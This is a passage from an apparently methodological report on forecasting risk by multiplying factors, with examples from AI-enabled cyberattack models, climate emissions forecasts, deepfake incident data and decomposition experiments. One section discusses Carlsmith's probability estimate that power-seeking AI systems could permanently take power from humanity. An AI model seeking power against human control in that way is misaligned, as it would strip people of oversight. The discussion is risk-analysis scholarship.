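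Its dollar total depends on a different assumption, that harm from the ten kinds of attack can be added up. Criminals often use one attack to start another. Suppose a password theft costs 20,000 dollars to clean up and has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a ransomware attack that costs 800,000 dollars. The expected harm is 100,000 dollars per theft, but if a forecaster also counts that ransomware as a separate attack, they count 80,000 dollars of the harm twice. The paper recommends replacing the sum with an attack tree, which is a branching diagram of how attacks lead to one another. Harm is then counted only at the ends of the branches. Murray and colleagues suggest linking their password-theft and ransomware models for a similar reason.

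### Alternative routes

As with biological attacks, treating every step as required understates the risk if some steps have substitutes. An attacker might be able to enter a network by phishing or through a software flaw. If each route works 30 per cent of the time and the attacker can try both, SaferAI's models, which treat such routes as independent, would give a 51 per cent chance of getting in. But if both routes work on the same careless firms, the chance is still only 30 per cent. Positive dependence raises the chance of completing a chain of required steps but lowers the chance that at least one alternative works. Murray and colleagues have a separate rule for cases where the attacker can try only one route, because a second option then helps only if the attacker knows which is better.

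The routes to a network break-in are fairly easy to count, but the routes to a catastrophe that has never happened are much harder. The best-known dispute about multiplying probabilities in AI risk is largely about this difficulty.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems it considers can plan, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. The report assigns each premise in its argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

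| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
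| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six (product) | about 5% |

Carlsmith treats the 5 per cent as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such routes. The estimate ranges from about 1 per cent with low values for every premise to about 40 per cent with high values. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

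The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *multiple stage fallacy*, illustrates it with Donald Trump's first campaign. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2 per cent. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent. Trump's success at the first four stages should have raised estimates of his chances at the remaining two, though a low overall estimate may have been reasonable in 2015.

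In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three objections to multiplying the probabilities of successive stages: people don't update their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones coming true, they overlook alternative routes to the outcome, and they prefer moderate probabilities. Because of this preference, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

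Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) applies these objections to Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain might put every premise near 50 per cent, which gives 1.6 per cent with six premises and 12.5 per cent with three. Carlsmith had also tried three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with six. These are one person's rough guesses, but they suggest that even a critic of the method can get a lower answer by adding premises.

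Soares suspects that some hidden cause links the premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to handle AI well or badly. If it handles AI well, the third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 10, 40 and 10 per cent. If it handles AI badly, they have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 per cent. The averages match Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 40, but the chance that all three are true is 22 per cent instead of 10, which raises the estimate for all six premises from 5 to 11 per cent. The example shows how much the estimate depends on whether Carlsmith updated far enough from one premise to the next. It doesn't prove that his figure is too low, because he did ask for conditional probabilities.

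If such systems became feasible decades before 2070, replacing the first premise's 65 per cent with 100 would raise the total only to 8 per cent. But Carlsmith's optimism about the third premise rests partly on having 50 years to make progress. With less time, the probability of the third premise should rise too, and perhaps those of several others.

In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith argues that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery is unlikely however one words it. He says that if the premises share a common cause, the forecaster should make that cause a separate premise. This addresses the dependence in the same way as splitting attacks by type of actor, provided the forecaster also includes the cases where that premise is false.

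Soares answers that listing requirements can make survival look unlikely too. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, its chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if some of these are missing, so this product understates the chance of survival for the same reason that his own understates the chance of catastrophe. To settle which calculation is closer, they would have to estimate how likely each outcome is when one of its supposed requirements is missing.

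*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error, in which someone makes almost any outcome look probable by adding more routes to it. For example, ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each make the outcome 40 per cent likely.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity could avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI, gave them chances of 10, 70, 70, 60 and 20 per cent, and concluded that all five would fail with a probability of 2.6 per cent. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that calling a probability conditional doesn't mean one has updated enough after the earlier ways have failed. The second way is that ordinary training makes AI safe, and the third is that better methods succeed if it doesn't. If ordinary training had failed, we might suspect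 that the problem was hard and give the better methods 30 per cent instead of 70. That change alone would raise the answer to 6 per cent. Harms also notes that the calculation leaves out misuse, to which the blogger separately gives 8 per cent, about three times the calculated risk from misalignment.

Neither side has shown that multiplying probabilities is wrong in principle. Jefftk points out that businesses successfully use the same calculation to predict how many website visitors will become customers. But businesses can count how many people reach each step, so they don't have to imagine what the people who got through the earlier steps are like. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such counts. When they multiply actors, attempts, success and damage, they can leave out alternative routes only in the steps that make up the chance of success.

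### When attackers and defenders react

People also create dependence by responding to one another. A forecaster can use two numbers to allow for easier attacks drawing in more attackers and prompting victims to keep better backups. Let a be the percentage rise in attempts, and d the percentage fall in damage per success, that follow a 1 per cent rise in the chance of success. If AI multiplies the chance of success by r, then for small responses of this kind added up:

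ratio of harm = r^(1 + a − d)

When the chance of success doubles and nobody reacts, harm doubles. If a is 0.5 and victims do nothing, harm rises 2.8-fold. With a still at 0.5, harm rises only 1.6-fold if d is 0.8, and doesn't rise at all if d is 1.5.

SaferAI's models include some of the attackers' response, because the experts could consider whether higher profits would attract new gangs. They leave out the victims' response. Murray and colleagues justify this omission by saying attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but even a slow response reduces harm eventually. They say their network can accommodate a defensive response, so adding one wouldn't necessarily mean starting again.

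A reaction can change several factors at once. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. Skipping encryption removes a step at which the attack could fail, but also spares victims the cost of restoring their files. A forecaster who updated the chance of success but not the damage would overestimate the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that if AI systems run attacks on their own, the number of attempted attacks may depend on what the systems can do rather than on how many criminals there are.

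Attackers also choose their targets, which makes it hard to estimate the value of a defence. *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) disputes the claim that the conditional probabilities used for natural hazards and engineered systems work equally well for terrorism. Defending one target can send attackers to another, whereas strengthening a city's buildings doesn't change where earthquakes strike. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year on banks, where 30 per cent succeed, and could attack hospitals instead, where 20 per cent would succeed. If banks cut the success rate to 10 per cent, a model with a fixed number of attempts on each target predicts 10 successes a year instead of 30. If the criminals all switch to hospitals, there will be 20 successes, all against hospitals.

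## What goes wrong when the factors change over time?

A product of factors can match every past year exactly and still give a bad forecast, because the forecaster has to estimate what each factor will be in future. Climate researchers have a long record of such forecasts. They use the Kaya identity:

carbon emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy

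Everything on the right cancels except carbon, so the equation holds in every year, even when the projections put into it are wrong. When factors multiply, their growth rates add (if measured on a logarithmic scale), and so do the errors in those rates. If a modeller projects income per person growing one percentage point a year too fast and gets the other three factors right, projected emissions will also grow one point a year too fast.

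The identity is a version of I = PAT, according to *3.2 Baseline scenarios* from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The identity splits the technology term, T, into energy per unit of income and carbon per unit of energy.

### Which factor caused the errors

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compared two sets of scenarios with what happened between 2005 and 2017. Emissions grew more slowly than in 83 per cent of the older scenarios and 73 per cent of the newer ones.

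The population projections were quite accurate. Projections of energy per unit of income were about right globally, although most scenarios overestimated it in rich countries and underestimated it in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Projections of carbon per unit of energy were slightly off. Most of the error came from income per person, because all the newer scenarios overestimated its growth in every region.

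The financial crisis explains nearly all of the income error in rich countries and a significant part of it in the former Soviet Union, but little of it elsewhere. In developing regions, projected growth was too high by roughly one to three percentage points a year, which over 12 years makes projected income 13 to 43 per cent too high. Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. Modellers could have expected some shocks, though they could hardly have predicted these particular ones. Recessions tend to be larger than booms, so projections that leave out both will be too high on average.

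The scenarios describe a world without climate policy, so they aren't quite forecasts. Policy might explain why carbon per unit of energy came out lower than projected, but it is less likely to explain the much larger error in income.

If a forecast overestimates growth for some years, the level it projects will also stay too high after growth recovers. Suppose a modeller projects that income will grow by 3 per cent a year, but it grows by only 1 per cent a year for 15 years. Even if growth then returns to 3 per cent, income will stay about 26 per cent below the projection. To catch up within 20 years, it would have to grow by 4.5 per cent a year. From calculations like this, Burgess and colleagues concluded that incomes were unlikely to catch up with the scenarios by 2040, but might do so by 2100.

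The factor that causes most of the error can also change. Burgess and colleagues compared the scenarios with the International Energy Agency's projections for 2020 to 2040 and found that carbon per unit of energy had become an important source of disagreement. The high-emission scenarios assumed that coal use would be much higher and that solar power would stay expensive.

### When a good total hides bad factors

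Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely*, used a shorter product that merges the last two factors into carbon per unit of income. They backtested the model three times, fitting it only to data up to 1980, 1990 and 2000 and comparing each forecast with actual emissions up to 2010. The largest miss was the rapid rise in emissions after 2000, which came mainly from China's growth. Emissions in that decade still stayed within the 90 per cent intervals of all three forecasts.

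The three tests all include the decade after 2000, so they are weaker evidence than three separate successes would be. The longest test covers 30 years, while the model forecasts up to 90 years ahead. Raftery and colleagues recommend treating the model's results as projections that assume the general range of past trends continues. They calculate that income per person accounts for 50 per cent of the uncertainty about emissions in 2100, carbon per unit of income for 48 per cent, and population for 2 per cent.

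Liu and Raftery (2021), in *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80%*, updated the model with data up to 2015. In an out-of-sample test, they forecast global temperatures for 2006 to 2015 from data up to 2005, and the recorded temperatures fell well within the forecast intervals. That supports the part of the model that turns emissions into warming, but it doesn't test the forecasts of the factors.

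*Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2025) tests the forecasts made from data up to 2015 against what happened over the next nine years. This is a stronger test than the earlier ones because Raftery and colleagues had published the method before most of those years.

| World, 2015 to 2024 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
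| Total income | about +32% | +41% |
| Carbon per unit of income | −20% | −25% |
| Carbon emissions | +5.3% | +5.6% |

The forecast of emissions was almost perfect, but only because two errors cancelled out. Total income ended up about 7 per cent higher than forecast, and carbon per unit of income about 6 per cent lower. (The forecast for total income is implied by the other two.)

Some of this cancelling follows from how the factors are defined. Income is the denominator of carbon per unit of income, so if income is 7 per cent higher than expected and emissions are unchanged, carbon per unit of income must be 6 or 7 per cent lower. But forecasters can't rely on errors to cancel out, since Raftery and colleagues had estimated the correlation between errors in the two factors, within a country, at only −0.16.

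Errors for individual countries were larger. American emissions fell by 10 per cent, though the median forecast was a 2 per cent rise. Germany's fell by 28 per cent, not the forecast 2 per cent.

The University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025) reports that carbon per unit of income has fallen by 3.1 per cent a year since the agreement, compared with 1.1 per cent before it. The 2015 forecast was a fall of 2.4 per cent a year. After nine years, the gap of 0.7 points puts carbon per unit of income only 6 per cent below the forecast, but the difference would be about 42 per cent if the gap lasted from 2024 to 2100.

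Long-range forecasts therefore change a lot as new data arrive. The median forecast using data up to 2015 had annual emissions falling by 10 per cent by the end of the century, whereas Jiang and colleagues, using data up to 2024, expect a fall of 64 per cent. Emissions are now a little under 40 billion tonnes a year, so the new median for 2100 is about 14 billion, just below the old 90 per cent interval of 15 to 71 billion. Either that interval was too narrow, or the new forecast gives too much weight to nine unusual years of new data.

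### Testing whether emissions are proportional to income

Technology changes as countries grow richer, so a forecaster can't assume that emissions will rise in proportion to income, as I = PAT implies they would if technology stayed the same. The useful number is the elasticity, the percentage change in emissions per person that accompanies a 1 per cent rise in income per person. It would be 1 everywhere if emissions were strictly proportional to income.

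*World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (2024) estimated the elasticity of emissions per person with respect to income separately for different periods, so that it could change over time. On average, emissions per person still rise with income, but the relationship is weakening. Among the richest fifth of countries, the average elasticity had turned negative by the last period, 2004 to 2018. About four-fifths of countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas had not separated growth from emissions, compared with 38 per cent in Europe.

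These results suggest that emissions aren't proportional to income, and Dietz and Rosa found evidence that they aren't proportional to population either. The results also show the danger of estimating an elasticity once and continuing to use it. If a forecaster assumes an income elasticity of 0.8 when the true figure has become −0.2, then for a 20 per cent rise in income they will forecast a 16 per cent rise in emissions per person, when the outcome is a 4 per cent fall. The results don't show that growth itself lowers emissions in rich countries, which may have adopted cleaner energy for other reasons.

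### When AI solves the benchmark

Models of AI-enabled attacks depend on a similar relationship, between an AI system's benchmark scores and the factors. Murray and colleagues deliberately keep this relationship fixed, so that anyone can enter a new system's scores on Cybench and BountyBench and get a new forecast. The highest level their experts considered is saturation, where AI reliably performs every task in both benchmarks.

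The model gives the same forecast for every system that solves all the tasks. Suppose the experts put an attacker's chance of success at 6 per cent without AI, 10 per cent with AI that solves half the tasks, and 15 per cent with AI that solves all of them. If one system only just solves every task and its successor can also run a whole break-in unaided, the forecast is 15 per cent for both. That estimate is best read as a minimum for later systems, provided that more capable AI gives attackers more help.

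Harder tests postpone the problem. SaferAI is adding tests in simulated networks, but Claude Mythos Preview has already completed one such test in most of its trials. A forecaster who expects a benchmark to be solved soon can compare its scale with that of a harder benchmark by running several systems on both while their scores on the old one still differ. Experts would still have to estimate what the higher scores mean for real attacks.

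The meaning of a score can also change over time, even when the score is well below the maximum. A system that solves half of the Cybench tasks might help criminals more in 2027 than a system with the same score did in 2025, because it costs less to run or because criminals have learned to use it. It might also help them less, if the tasks have leaked into its training data and it has memorized the answers.

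The baseline also becomes harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues base it partly on past cases, but once most criminals use AI, new cases no longer show what attackers would achieve without it. If the number of gangs would have grown by 5 per cent a year even without AI, it would be 28 per cent higher after five years, and a forecaster who kept the old baseline would attribute that increase to AI.

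### Predicting uplift by regression

Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing some of this judgement with data. Developers release new models much faster than researchers can run trials with human participants, which may take months. A regression could use the completed trials to predict the uplift from a new model:

uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Each β is the change in uplift that accompanies a one-point rise in that score. Developers would run new trials only as spot checks, or when predicted uplift passed a set threshold. The benchmarks would depend on the type of harm. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions. For cyberattacks, they suggest tests of general coding and exploit writing.

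The main advantage of the regression is that each new trial would test its prediction, whereas an expert's estimate of annual harm may never be clearly tested. But there is very little data to fit it to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks. Five report an uplift ratio, all of them in biology. The only cyber evaluation on the list doesn't report one.

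The biological results also differ too much between trials of the same model. Anthropic's reports give ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2.5 and 1.82 for Claude Opus 4. A model's benchmark scores don't change between trials, so these differences must come from the tasks, the participants or chance. With so few results and so much noise, a regression on several benchmarks could fit past results closely and still predict almost nothing about new ones.

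The harmless tasks in these trials may also be poor substitutes for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a substitute task if performance on it explained more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. A forecast of real uplift would include this error as well as the error from the regression.

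The form of the equation matters too. It needs a constant term, because an AI system that scores zero on everything should have an uplift of 1, meaning that it leaves people's performance unchanged. Since uplift will later multiply a baseline, it may be more natural to predict its logarithm. Suppose trials found an uplift of 1.3 for a model that scored 40 per cent on some benchmark and 1.7 for one that scored 60. A straight line through the uplifts predicts 2.5 at a score of 100, while a straight line through their logarithms predicts 2.9. Neither prediction can go any higher, because 100 is the maximum score, so solved benchmarks are as much of a problem for a regression as for SaferAI's experts. The coefficients may also change over time, as the elasticity of emissions did, for example if people become better at working with AI.

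### Attacks that have no baseline

Some attacks may be impossible without AI, so uplift has no baseline above zero to multiply. Suppose nobody could run a certain fraud before, and AI now allows 2,000 attempts a year, of which 5 per cent succeed and cost the victim 20,000 dollars each. Harm rises from zero to 2 million dollars a year. That rise can't be expressed as a ratio or divided among the factors using logarithms, because division by zero is undefined and zero has no logarithm.

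The forecaster can still multiply the new factors directly, as in this example, but the numbers are hard to find because past attacks provide none. SaferAI left new kinds of attack out of its models. Similarly, Raftery and colleagues chose not to model a sudden, massive shift to alternative energy because they considered it speculative.

A forecaster can restore the baseline by using a wider category. For example, the new fraud could count as one way of tricking firms into making payments, which criminals did long before AI. The new method then appears in the forecast as more attempts or a higher chance of success. This works as long as the new attacks do about as much damage as the old ones. If they cost victims 100 times as much, the old damage figures will be a poor guide. The forecaster must also allow for criminals who switch from the old method to the new one.

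A trial may record no successes just because its sample is small. If the true success rate without AI is one in 1,000, a group of 50 people will have no successes about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose three of 50 people succeed with AI and none of 50 succeed without it. The measured uplift is infinite, which would trigger Vaccaro and colleagues' warning of a new ability. But no successes among 50 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent, about the same as the rate measured with AI.

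Statisticians sometimes add a small number to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Adding 0.5 to both counts gives an uplift of 7, and adding 0.1 gives 31, so the answer depends mostly on the number added. It's better to report the two success rates with their ranges.

### Dating a break in deepfake incidents

If a factor can change suddenly, a forecaster needs to know when it last did, to avoid averaging the old conditions with the new. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* looks for such a change in 296 deepfake incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between March 2017 and September 2025.

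Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. The paper therefore measures exposure by the popularity of eight programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can bookmark a program with a star. Each star loses half its weight every two years, to allow for programs going out of date. The paper then fits this equation, where t is time and media attention comes from Google searches for "deepfake":

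expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media attention)

The signal is the logarithm of the ratio of recorded to expected incidents. An algorithm that searches for shifts in the signal's average found one in March 2022, and the signal stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. The paper connects this shift with the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

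The dates don't fit that explanation. The paper's own appendix credits Roop with triggering a "viral explosion" in 2023, at least nine months after the break. The number of recorded incidents also stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The date of the break itself depends on the settings:

| Version of the analysis | Main rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, stars lose half their weight in 24 months | March 2022 |
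| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Sensitivity check with 24 months again | September 2021 |
| Algorithm set to find more breaks | January 2023 |

The first and third versions report the same 24 months and the same penalty for adding breaks, so they should agree. Only the last date falls in the year the appendix gives for Roop's spread. The paper's sensitivity checks support a move from a lower level to a higher one, but they don't establish its month or cause.

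The signal also probably doesn't measure danger per use. The expected number of incidents already includes a curved time trend, which absorbs any steady growth in incidents per unit of exposure, so the signal shows only departures from that curve. At least four-fifths of the months before July 2020 had no incidents, and because zero has no logarithm, the early part of the signal depends on the small number used in its place.

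The measure of exposure also has problems. GitHub stars measure programmers' interest, so they don't count people who make deepfakes on a website without visiting GitHub. The index covers the eight programs that were most popular as of December 2025, so it leaves out any that were popular in 2018 and then disappeared. The paper also rescales the index to run from 10 to 100, so it cannot show more than a tenfold rise. If real use grew 200-fold, the calculated growth in incidents per use would be 20 times too high.

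Whether the break is "lasting" also depends on the settings. When the algorithm is set to find more breaks, the signal returns almost to its average from February 2025, even though incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, because the stars had grown even faster. The paper leaves open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous per use or the software's popularity had just grown faster than incidents had.

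The unadjusted number of recorded incidents rose from an average of 0.7 a month between October 2021 and December 2022 to 6.7 a month over the next two years. To forecast the following 12 months, the paper fitted three standard statistical models to the monthly counts. One predicted 8.8 incidents a month by treating the recent level as a plateau, another predicted 16.4 by extending the upward trend, and the third predicted 2.6 on the assumption that the peak had passed.

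## Are forecasts more accurate when people split them into factors?

A product of factors can have any of these faults and still be more accurate than a direct estimate of the total. Researchers have compared the two approaches since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate quantities listed in almanacs.

### Experiments with known answers

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania. About half of each class estimated a quantity directly. The others answered several smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers into an estimate. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, these students estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families that had a camera, the share of those that had a Polaroid,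 the packs used per owner, and the share of film that was colour.

Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. If the true answer is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of five. They made 13 comparisons across five questions and three sets of students. Splitting reduced the median error in 11, left it unchanged in one and slightly increased it in one.

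Splitting helped most on the questions the students knew least about. Direct estimates of the number of American families were typically off by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4, so there was little to improve. For the pounds of tobacco produced in a year, 64 per cent of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of split ones. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia's high school students had sent in for a radio competition (66.5 million). In one set of students, splitting cut the median error on this question from a factor of 831 to 148, which is still too large for the estimates to be useful.

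MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) also found that splitting helped on 16 similar problems. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) sorted 11 of these problems by the size of the answer and how much people disagreed. On six problems with huge answers and wide disagreement, such as the amount of mail that post offices handle, the group's average direct estimate was typically off by a factor of 99, and its average split estimate by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and close agreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting increased the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

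MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to estimate quantities directly or in parts.

| Quantity | True answer | Direct estimates off by a factor of | Split estimates off by a factor of | Direct error ÷ split error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
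| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 20 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 |
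| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

Splitting clearly made answers more accurate on the coin, area, car accident and wheat questions, and clearly made them less accurate on the immigrant question. The differences on the other five questions could be due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for the six largest quantities as a roughly 20-fold improvement in accuracy. They subtracted one error factor from the other, so a fall from 33.9 to 1.7 counts as 32. Dividing one by the other instead, as in the last column, gives a median improvement of about fourfold. For the four smaller quantities, splitting typically increased the error by about half.

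### Why splitting helps or hurts

Armstrong and colleagues expected errors in the factors to cancel out. Suppose 200 gangs make five attempts each, for a total of 1,000. A forecaster who guesses 300 gangs and three attempts each is 50 per cent too high on one factor and 40 per cent too low on the other, but the product, 900, is only 10 per cent too low. If one factor is poorly known, though, its error can be too large for the others to offset. Someone who gets the number of gangs right but guesses 100 attempts each will expect 20,000 attempts, which is 20 times the true number. A direct guess of 3,000 would have been much closer.

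The largest gains probably come from reducing an error that most people share, rather than from individual errors cancelling. Averaging many people's direct estimates also lets individual errors cancel, yet in the 1988 experiment the averages for large quantities were still off by a factor of about 99, so most people must have been wrong in the same direction. In the 1994 experiment, at least three-quarters of the direct estimates of the US area, the car accidents and the men's trousers were too low. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people with no feel for very large numbers pick a smaller number that sounds more reasonable. Splitting lets them work with percentages and averages per person, which are easier to picture.

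Splitting can also force people to estimate numbers they find harder. When MacGregor and Armstrong asked directly how many Argentines moved to the United States each year, the middle half of the answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, and the true number was 2,800. The split version included the US population, so the other parts had to reduce roughly 250 million to 2,800, a factor of about 90,000. A quarter of the split estimates were above 500,000. The median error for the population was only a factor of two, so most of the error came from the other parts.

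Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found no overall benefit from splitting. They asked people for a probability distribution, including a median and extreme values, for each of several almanac quantities. People either estimated the quantity directly, estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, or chose and estimated their own parts. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians, whoever chose the parts. It also had no significant effect on calibration, which is how closely the share of true answers that fall within people's ranges matches the share people expect.

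Splitting did reverse the direction of the errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and many true answers were above the value that people had given only a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded. Split estimates tended to be too high, and many true answers were below their 1st percentile. The 1994 experiment shows some of the same reversal, since at least three-quarters of the split estimates for shoes and wheat were too high.

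Splitting made people slightly less overconfident in the 1994 experiment. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9 per cent of their answers to be within 10 per cent of the truth, but only 10.9 per cent were. For those who split, the figures were 32.6 and 9.0 per cent. The gap narrowed because people were less confident, even though slightly fewer of their answers were that close.

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting an estimate only if people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It describes the method as most useful for very uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or amounts in unfamiliar units. It warns that correlated errors are especially damaging when the parts are multiplied, and advises using several people and several ways of splitting where possible.

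People's confidence in their estimates of the parts isn't a reliable guide to accuracy. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in Henrion and colleagues' experiment said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, but splitting didn't make their estimates more accurate.

Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that the review found a 42 per cent reduction in error under high uncertainty, based on 15 tests from three studies. The tests are probably the high-uncertainty problems in the experiments of 1975 (three problems), 1988 (six) and 1994 (six), in which case the 42 per cent figure summarises the same evidence.

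### Splitting a trend

In those experiments, people estimated quantities that already existed. Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, tested the method on forecasts, using 12 yearly series that included road accidents, airline accidents and sales of personal computers. They looked for series that some forces pushed up and others pushed down, and split them into parts that each had a consistent direction. Green and colleagues give the example of splitting road deaths into miles travelled, which usually grow, and deaths per mile, which usually fall. Multiplying these two is the same as multiplying exposure by harm rate.

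In an invented example, people drive 100 billion miles in the first year, and annual mileage rises by 50 billion every ten years. Deaths per billion miles start at 10 and fall by two every ten years. Annual deaths are then 1,000 at the start and 1,200 after both ten and twenty years. A forecaster who looks only at the total will see it levelling off and predict about 1,200 deaths after thirty years. Extending each factor's trend gives 250 billion miles and four deaths per billion, or 1,000 deaths. If both factors instead changed by a constant percentage every year, the total would too, and both methods would give the same forecast.

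Collopy and Yokum made 800 forecasts, one to ten years ahead. They expected splitting to help if each part had a consistent direction and was fairly easy to forecast, which they could check by using earlier years to forecast later ones. In the nine series that at least partly met these conditions, splitting cut the median percentage error by more than half. In the other three, it made little difference.

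### How finely to split

Each extra factor gives the forecaster another number to get wrong. If the errors are independent and equally large, a product of n factors is uncertain by the error in one factor raised to the power √n. Splitting therefore makes an estimate more accurate only if each part is better known than in this table:

| Uncertainty of a direct estimate | Two parts | Four parts | Nine parts |
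|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Factor of 100 | 26 | 10 | 4.6 |

For example, if a direct estimate could be off by a factor of 10, splitting it into four parts is worthwhile only if people know each part to within about a factor of three. If the errors are positively correlated, people need to know the parts even more accurately.

Murray and colleagues discuss this trade-off for models of AI-enabled attacks. They argue that smaller parts are easier to estimate because an expert has less to weigh at once. A detailed model can also show which step a defence should target and where more research would reduce the uncertainty most. Benchmarks usually test narrow skills, so they are easier to match to a narrow step than to a whole attack.

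Their main argument against more detail is that experts can often judge an outcome without knowing every way it could happen. An expert can estimate how often state hackers get into a network from a general impression of the hackers' past success, whereas a model that lists the ways in will inevitably miss some. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate a small step. If one has a stolen password in mind and another a software flaw, their combined estimate may not describe any real attack. Estimating more steps also takes more of the experts' time.

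Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model separates the different ways AI could affect it. They stop early if choosing the parts would introduce more error than leaving the step whole. This usually happens when there is data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. Suppose insurers knew that 30 per cent of break-ins at small firms led to stolen data. Splitting the theft into finding the data, copying it and getting it out would mean guessing three probabilities instead of using the measured one.

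They also tested whether an expert could spot bad estimates of the factors. They altered three of 12 probabilities, along with the written reasons for those three, and asked a cybersecurity specialist to review all 12. The specialist objected to all three altered estimates. This result is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one person, who may have noticed the false reasons more than the numbers. It also doesn't show that the original 12 estimates were accurate.

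*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines a similar question for forecasts made by averaging over scenarios instead of multiplying factors. It focuses on how informative the scenarios are and how precisely people can estimate the outcome in each.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

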